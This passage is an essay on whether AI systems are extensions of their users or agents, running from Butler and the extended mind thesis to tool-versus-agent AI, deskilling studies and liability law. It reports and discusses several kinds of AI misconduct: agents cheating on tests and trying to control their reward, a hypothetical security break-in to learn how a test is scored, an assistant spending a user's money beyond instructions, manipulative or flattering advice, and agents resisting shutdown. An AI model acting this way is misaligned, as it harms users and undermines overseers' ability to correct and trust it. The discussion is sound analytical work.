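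Others have applied the thesis to the models themselves. *The Library Theorem* (2026) concerns a language model with an indexed store of files, which it can search for information that does not fit in the text it is processing. It argues that the files do the same job as a larger capacity for text would, so by the parity principle the model and its files make up one thinking system. If the model ignores the index and answers from its training, the system is no longer extended. Here the machine has the pocket-book. The theorem is a useful result about how much more such a system can do with an index than without one. But Adams and Aizawa's objection applies as it did to Otto, since a large gain from using something does not make it part of the user.

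### When the notebook composes its own entries

Otto wrote his notebook himself. Clark and Chalmers ask whether he would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped in, and they leave the question open. This question now comes up in everyday use of AI assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users since 2024 and to draw on their earlier conversations since 2025. Users can read and delete the saved notes, but they may never have consciously accepted them. The condition that a person must have accepted the information in the past looked optional in 1998, but it now distinguishes a record of what someone thought from a suggestion about what to think.

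Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for a process between intending something oneself and extending one's thinking into an object. Suppose a writer begins a sentence, the software suggests an ending, and she accepts it because it seems to be what she meant. She neither composed the ending nor simply looked it up. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider this closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. It is hard to tell afterwards, perhaps especially for her, whether the software completed her thought or replaced it.

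Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can encourage a mistake as well as preserve it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) starts from the example of Otto and argues that people who rely on a chatbot to think and remember can come to share delusions with it. Sometimes the chatbot introduces the error, and sometimes it affirms and elaborates a false belief the user already held. One example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him. The case shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't show that the delusion was literally spread across Chail and the software. One could also say, as Rupert presumably would, that Chail had a delusion and the chatbot made it worse.

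The provider can also change the system for all its users at once, while they are relying on it, which the maker of a Filofax could not do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That August it replaced an older model with a new one, then restored the old one for paying customers after protests.

If an assistant were part of its user's mind, such changes would alter that mind as well as the service. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) applies this idea to the right to mental integrity, which protects people against interference with their minds. If minds extend into objects, the right would cover much more than the brain, and might protect some devices as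 parts of their users. A company that deleted a customer's stored notes might then have injured him as well as broken a contract.

Whether something is part of a person depends less on who owns it than on whether the owner can alter it for their own purposes while the user still trusts it. A man might lease an artificial leg and walk on it as well as if he had bought it. The person who leases it to him has little to gain from controlling where he walks, but a company might profit by steering its customers' choices.

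The limb view accommodates a rented assistant more easily than the extended mind thesis does. Butler already counted hired services as limbs, so a monthly subscription would not have troubled him. But this is because his standard for a limb is so low. He could call the assistant an addition to its user's powers without claiming that the user believes what it produces.

### What people can still do without the AI

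Earlier inventions raised similar fears. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for a randomised experiment with college students, mentions worries that calculators would weaken arithmetic and search engines would weaken memory. The defender of machines in *Erewhon* feared that the human body would wither over many generations, whereas AI researchers have been looking for losses within months, or even within an hour.

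They usually take the AI away and test what people can do alone. Such tests cannot show whether the AI had been part of anyone's mind, because Clark and Chalmers and Rupert would all expect people to do worse without it. Clark and Chalmers expect a person to do worse after losing an outside part of the system, just as he would after losing part of his brain. Otto, for example, would fail a memory test without his notebook. Rupert would expect the same of someone who had lost a good tool. The tests do show how much a user can still do when the service fails or he stops paying for it.

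Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

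The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, but the study did not assign patients at random to the earlier or the later period. The patients may have differed, and the centres were busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI should have raised that figure, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection both with and without it. The study gives other hospitals a reason to watch for such losses, but it does not prove that AI caused this one.

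Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied memory in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people writing short essays. One third of the participants used ChatGPT, another third used a search engine, and the rest used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also showed weaker links between the activity of different brain regions.

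People remember less of what they did not write, so the result on quoting does not show that anyone's memory had got worse. The gap also narrowed in later sessions, when people knew that the question was coming. In a fourth session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it, but only 18 people returned, too few to establish a lasting effect. The team released the study before peer review, and critics have questioned its small sample and its analysis of the brain recordings. The quoting result is still the most interesting one for the pocket-book, because Otto could have quoted his notebook no better, but he had at least once known what was in it.

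A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported on 52 programmers, mostly in junior jobs, who had to use a set of programming tools that was new to them. In a quiz shortly afterwards, those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those without one scored 67 per cent. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could have been chance. Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, it probably caused the lower scores, but the quiz tested new learning once, not the loss of an old skill. Some people with the assistant did well, particularly those who asked it to explain things, but they chose to use it that way and may have been better learners to begin with.

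Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the design of the assistant with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version of the same model that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and some without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48 per cent and the version with hints by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints did about as well as that group. The hints prevented the harm but did not make pupils better at mathematics on their own, and the experiment covered only one school and a few lessons.

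## Limb or agent in the debate over AI

Butler gives two different accounts of what directs a machine. In "Lucubratio Ebria", the owner directs it, and a rich man's will "represents the motive power of a thousand horses". In the letter of 1863, people keep giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", and a machine with enough of it would still need people for fuel and repairs but would no longer need them to direct it.

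AI researchers make a similar distinction between tools and agents. A tool AI gives information or performs an operation, such as listing trains, and leaves the choice of action to a person. An agent, like Butler's coachman, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, such as picking a train and buying the ticket.

The distinction between tool and agent only partly matches Butler's distinction between limb and successor. A tool need not be part of anyone's body. Software that a bank uses to score a man's loan application is a tool, but it is not his limb. Most of Butler's limbs also do more than a tool AI that only advises. His watch informs its owner, but his spade digs and his train travels.

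| | Adds to the powers of the person concerned | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A map program, for the driver who uses it | The bank's scoring software, for the applicant |
| Agent | A coachman who drives where his master wants to go | A program that pursues a goal nobody gave it |

The successor view requires more than an agent. It requires agents with aims of their own that people can no longer stop.

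### Advice without action

Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool AI in 2012. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI. The institute expected a machine far more intelligent than people to maximise some measure of success, called a utility function, and wanted to make sure that the function suited human beings. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 experts had checked the design, switching on such a machine would have an over 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

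Karnofsky's alternative was something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, he asks for another. In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they can choose which kind of program to write. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best answers with a score for each.

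The great advantage of a tool over an agent is that a person sees a bad plan before anything happens. The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas anyone reading a tool's list of plans would reject it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that bad plans may be much harder to recognise. The true reason a chess program recommends a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user must either take the advice on faith or ask for an explanation he can follow, and the program must then select its words by their effect on him. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the program answers that he will certainly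 die soon. He kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost. In a case like this, the program acts by giving advice, and the reader serves as its limb by carrying out the action.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and factory robots act without suggesting actions first. He was right, but this shows only that people often prefer not to be asked. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might collect data with less and less human review as each step proved reliable. That is sensible, but if people do the same for every kind of action, they will eventually have an agent that nobody decided to build. The anti-machine writer in *Erewhon* expected machines to change from servants into masters in much this way.

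### The cost of waiting for a person

One commenter in that discussion compared looking up the way to the airport with taking a taxi there. Few people want directions for their own sake. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, built a larger argument on this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016. He thinks agents will displace tools because agents do more of what people want, and do it faster.

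The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose that a person's checking takes a fraction $h$ of the time a task needs, and that engineers make everything else $s$ times faster. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ becomes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's share trading, better software can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that removes the overseer has no such limit. The better the software becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

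The person may not be much of a safeguard by then either. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

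Branwen argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. This is less convincing as an argument against tools, because many of his examples are choices inside a calculation, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. A program can make those choices without the power to spend money or drive a car.

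Branwen's economic argument is stronger, but it shows only that people will be tempted to adopt agents, not that they inevitably will. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. Karnofsky had already considered that a programmer might build an agent to win a race for power. He replied that such a programmer would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But the trading firm in Branwen's example may adopt an agent just to stay in business, without being greedy or reckless, like the manufacturers in *Erewhon* who have to keep buying better machines.

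Branwen also shows that a tool can direct people without being an agent. Drivers who follow a route-planning program become "appendages" of it, he writes, using Marx's word for factory workers. They can even make traffic worse for everybody, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each with a wide road and a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. If half the drivers take each route, the narrow road takes 20 minutes and the whole journey takes 65.

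Now suppose the program finds a short cut of almost no length from the end of one narrow road to the start of the other. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, so each driver does better by using both narrow roads. When they all do, the journey takes 80 minutes, a quarter of an hour longer than before, even though each driver has a limb that obeys him perfectly.

### Agents as products

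In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind. Companies develop AI systems to perform services, such as translating languages or designing parts, and one of these services could be developing further services. Together, the systems might do everything people expect of a superintelligent machine, with no single system in charge. Drexler accepts that some of the systems would be agents, but he told an audience at EA Global (2018), a conference on doing good effectively, that agents "are not central, they are products."

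Drexler's model is close to Butler's picture of the rich man, who has many limbs, none of which controls the others. The strongest argument for it is that a system can be extremely good at one service without having goals outside it. A superhuman translator, for example, has no obvious use for power over anything else.

The model also offers an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. Let $U(a)$ be how well action $a$ would turn out for a client, and let $P(a\mid m)$ be the probability that he takes that action after reading message $m$. If developers train an adviser purely for good results, it will look for the message that maximises

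$$\sum_a P(a\mid m)\,U(a).$$

A false message can score highly here if it frightens the client into a good choice. Developers could instead train the adviser to estimate $U(a)$ for each option and report the estimates. The client's reaction is then not part of the calculation, so the training does not reward manipulation. But Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", since clients choose their advisers and may prefer a flattering one.

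The main difficulty is that somebody has to combine all these services, and many people would gladly pay for a machine to do it. Someone who wants more money would rather have a system that earns it than a catalogue of services. Drexler holds that competition gives firms little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI, because human guidance adds value. That may be true of a company choosing its next product, but it is less likely to be true of someone choosing a train. Since 2019, developers have also built single language models that translate, write programs and operate other software, so the services are less separate than in his model.

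### A scientist without aims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of an AI that does not act, and proposes a way to build one. The paper argues that nobody yet knows how to give an agent the right goal. Developers may specify the goal badly and leave a loophole, or the agent may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour later. The agent may also gain control of whatever measures its success and give itself the highest score. An agent that could do this would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

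Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", which has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train it to explain what people write and do, whereas today's language models learn to imitate people. It could therefore describe how a liar behaves without learning to lie. The danger remains that its forecasts would change events, as a prediction about an election might, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen in a world where the AI did not exist.

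They want it to help scientists, but also to restrain the agents that other people build. An agent would propose an action $a$, and the Scientist AI would estimate the risk. The action could go ahead only if

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,\text{circumstances})<\varepsilon,$$

where people choose the limit $\varepsilon$ according to how much risk they will tolerate. Among Butler's limbs, this system would be a pair of spectacles that also served as a brake.

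The best argument for the proposal is that understanding the world does not seem to require wanting anything from it. The best objection is that somebody could easily give the system goals again. If a system can reliably predict what would follow from any action, a short program can query it about a thousand actions and carry out the most profitable one. Karnofsky relied on being able to remove the second step of an agent, but the same separation lets a less careful person restore it. Branwen adds that he took the danger of agents inside tools more seriously after seeing GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, play the part of an agent. Training a system to explain rather than imitate might avoid this, but the 2025 paper set out a research plan, and testing its argument would require a working system.

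### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare its importance to that of electricity and object to hopes and fears that picture it as a separate species. Bengio and colleagues cite some writers who liken superhuman agents to a new species with more intellect than ours, much as Cellarius proposed a new kingdom of life.

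The best support for the normal view is that new machines take time to change the world. In their 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explain that an agent that books travel may have to learn from failures in real bookings, and few customers want their own bookings to fail. Narayanan found AI systems that write research reports more useful than those that shop, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money.

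Cotra asked whether heads of companies might end up in charge only on paper, because rivals who let AI make every decision would beat anyone who did not. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way but expected it to take decades, and compared it to the way companies now depend on the internet. Cotra thought it might take only a few years and begin inside the AI companies. The internet comparison is not very reassuring, because a firm that would collapse without the internet still chooses its own strategy, and Cotra was asking about firms that leave that choice to AI.

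In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not explain what it counted as human help. A person who writes thousands of lines of instructions has put a good deal of their own will into the result. The researchers still accepted that the case added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

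That month they also argued against strict limits on what AI companies may release, partly because such limits restrict the makers of a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. This objection is reasonable when a criminal is involved, but it does not apply when an agent does something harmful that no user asked for.

### Agents outside their instructions

Developers have already seen small cases of this. Kapoor and Narayanan note that agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run of Google's operating-system project, so the team added measures against cheating and ran the task again. Bengio and colleagues cite a model that tried and failed to gain control of its reward mechanism.

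In a more serious hypothetical case, a developer tests its agents' skill in computer security, and the agents break into another company's systems to find out how the test is scored.

Such a break-in would not show that machines want to rule anybody, because an agent that goes too far to understand its score is still pursuing its task. But the limb view has trouble with the case because no person wants the break-in. The developer wants a test result, and the other company wants its systems left alone. If a limb moves as its owner wills, the agents are not acting as anyone's limbs during the break-in.

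### A journey to Edinburgh

Most people will meet the problem in a milder form. Suppose a woman in London tells an AI assistant to get her to Edinburgh by noon on Friday for no more than £200, and lets it use her bank card. The assistant buys a train ticket for £110, travel insurance for £15 and a hotel room for £70. The total of £195 is within her limit, but she had not asked for insurance and was going to stay with her sister.

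A tool AI would have shown her the trains and left the buying to her. It might have shown the insurance too, perhaps with the box already ticked, but she could have unticked it.

Suppose an AI assistant books a hotel room that its user did not want. On the limb view, the purchase is hers, because she gave the assistant a task and a card, and the hotel had no reason to doubt that she wanted the room. People likewise pay for the glasses their hands knock over. But a hand knocks over a glass by accident, while the assistant selected a hotel, compared prices and filled in her name. The limb view settles who should deal with the bill, but it does not explain why the assistant made the booking.

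The successor view is about what happens next. The traveller may find most of the assistant's additions convenient and stop reading the receipts. If other travellers do the same, the railway may close its ticket offices and sell only through assistants. People would then depend on machines that make more and more of their choices, without having agreed to it. This is a real possibility, but the hotel room is poor evidence for it, because the assistant gains nothing from the room that would help it rule anyone.

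She needs to know why the assistant made the extra purchases. It may have inferred from earlier trips that she usually stays the night, which is the kind of mistake a considerate servant makes. Its training may have rewarded complete itineraries, so it learned to fill every gap. Or its developer may earn a commission on insurance. She could tell it to buy only the ticket and see whether it stops. If it does, she has a clumsy limb that she can correct. An investigator could remove the commission and see whether the assistant stops buying insurance. If so, it was acting partly as the developer's limb, spending her money for the developer's benefit.

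The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose might not have stopped any of this. A system that looks for catastrophes would not flag a hotel booking unless somebody had set it to count unauthorised spending as a harm.

### What keeps a coachman his master's limb

Butler's coachman is an agent, but nobody would say that a carriage with a coachman is out of its owner's control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control in machines and animals, described how hard it is to combine judgement with obedience. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

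Strict obedience cannot be what makes the coachman a limb. A master who has ordered his coachman through a flooded ford should be glad if the coachman takes the bridge instead. Even a natural limb sometimes acts without orders, as when a hand pulls back from a hot stove before its owner feels the pain.

English judges had to decide when a master was liable for a servant who strayed from his work. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart had knocked a man down, and the driver may have been visiting a friend at the time. The judge told the jury that the master must pay if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". By this test, the hotel room in Edinburgh looks like a detour and the imagined break-in like a frolic. But the rule assumes that a servant on a frolic can answer for it himself. An AI agent has no money and cannot go to prison,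 so the user or the company also has to answer for what it does on a frolic.

Ownership does not settle the matter either. In *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), two ladies owned a carriage but hired the horses and driver from a stable-keeper. The same man usually drove them, wearing livery they had provided. One day he left the horses unattended, and they bolted and injured someone. The court held that he was the stable-keeper's servant. People who use AI assistants are in a similar position to the ladies. They supply the task and the bank card, while a company supplies the assistant to millions of customers and can retrain it overnight.

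Shared aims help, but a traveller's sister can also want her to reach Edinburgh without being her limb. A coachman need not care about the opera he drives his master to, as long as he earns his wages by getting there. A serious conflict of aims is dangerous mainly because it gives the coachman a reason to hide what he is doing.

Oversight is the best candidate for what makes an agent a person's limb, if it means the power to notice what the agent is doing and stop it in time. A master asleep in his carriage still has the coachman as a limb, as long as he could wake, knock on the roof and have him stop. An agent can therefore serve as a person's limb while it is on that person's business and he can still correct it. He can lose that control because the agent evades him. Even if the agent doesn't want power, he can lose control because he no longer understands what it is doing, or because stopping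 to check would ruin him, as it might ruin Branwen's trading firm.

### What the word "limb" shows and hides

Calling an AI system a limb makes it harder for people to blame the machine. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. When he asked for the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him. The chatbot, which Butler would have called one of the airline's limbs, was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers.

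Calling agents limbs also raises the question of who can afford them. In 1865 Butler measured a rich man by the horse-power he could pay for, and one could now measure him by the number of agents he can pay to run. A company with a thousand agents can search for bargains, write complaints and bring lawsuits against someone who has only a free assistant. Narayanan points out that an AI that is good at running companies gives no company an advantage if its competitors have copies. The advantage comes from having more or better agents than other people, so the difference between rich and poor matters more than the power of the machines alone.

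But calling an AI agent a limb can also hide where its goals come from. An arm has no goals apart from its owner's, whereas an AI agent has habits from its training, and the user has seen neither the training nor the habits. If she thinks of the agent as her arm, she may assume an unwanted purchase was her own mistake and never check whether someone earned a commission on it.

Calling an AI assistant a limb also hides the developer's role. In Butler's essay, each limb belongs to one person at a time, or to several who want the same thing, such as the passengers on a train. An assistant works for its user under rules that a company sets and can change. The company can therefore alter every user's limb at once, which even a Rothschild could not have done to the people of London. It might be more accurate to say that the user and the company share the limb, and that the company has more control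 over it.

### Who had read Butler

Butler's documented influence on AI comes from his view of machines as humanity's successors. In a lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that machines that could think would probably soon surpass humans. He expected them to take control eventually, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

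There is no comparable evidence for the limb view. Karnofsky took his idea of a tool from Google Maps and other software, and Drexler took his from the way companies develop AI, so neither needed Butler's article. Butler anticipated the questions about wealth and responsibility, because he had noticed that people can extend their powers by hiring and buying. But he did not anticipate the central idea of tool AI, which is to let a machine work out what to do without letting it act, since the coachman in his article drives from the start.
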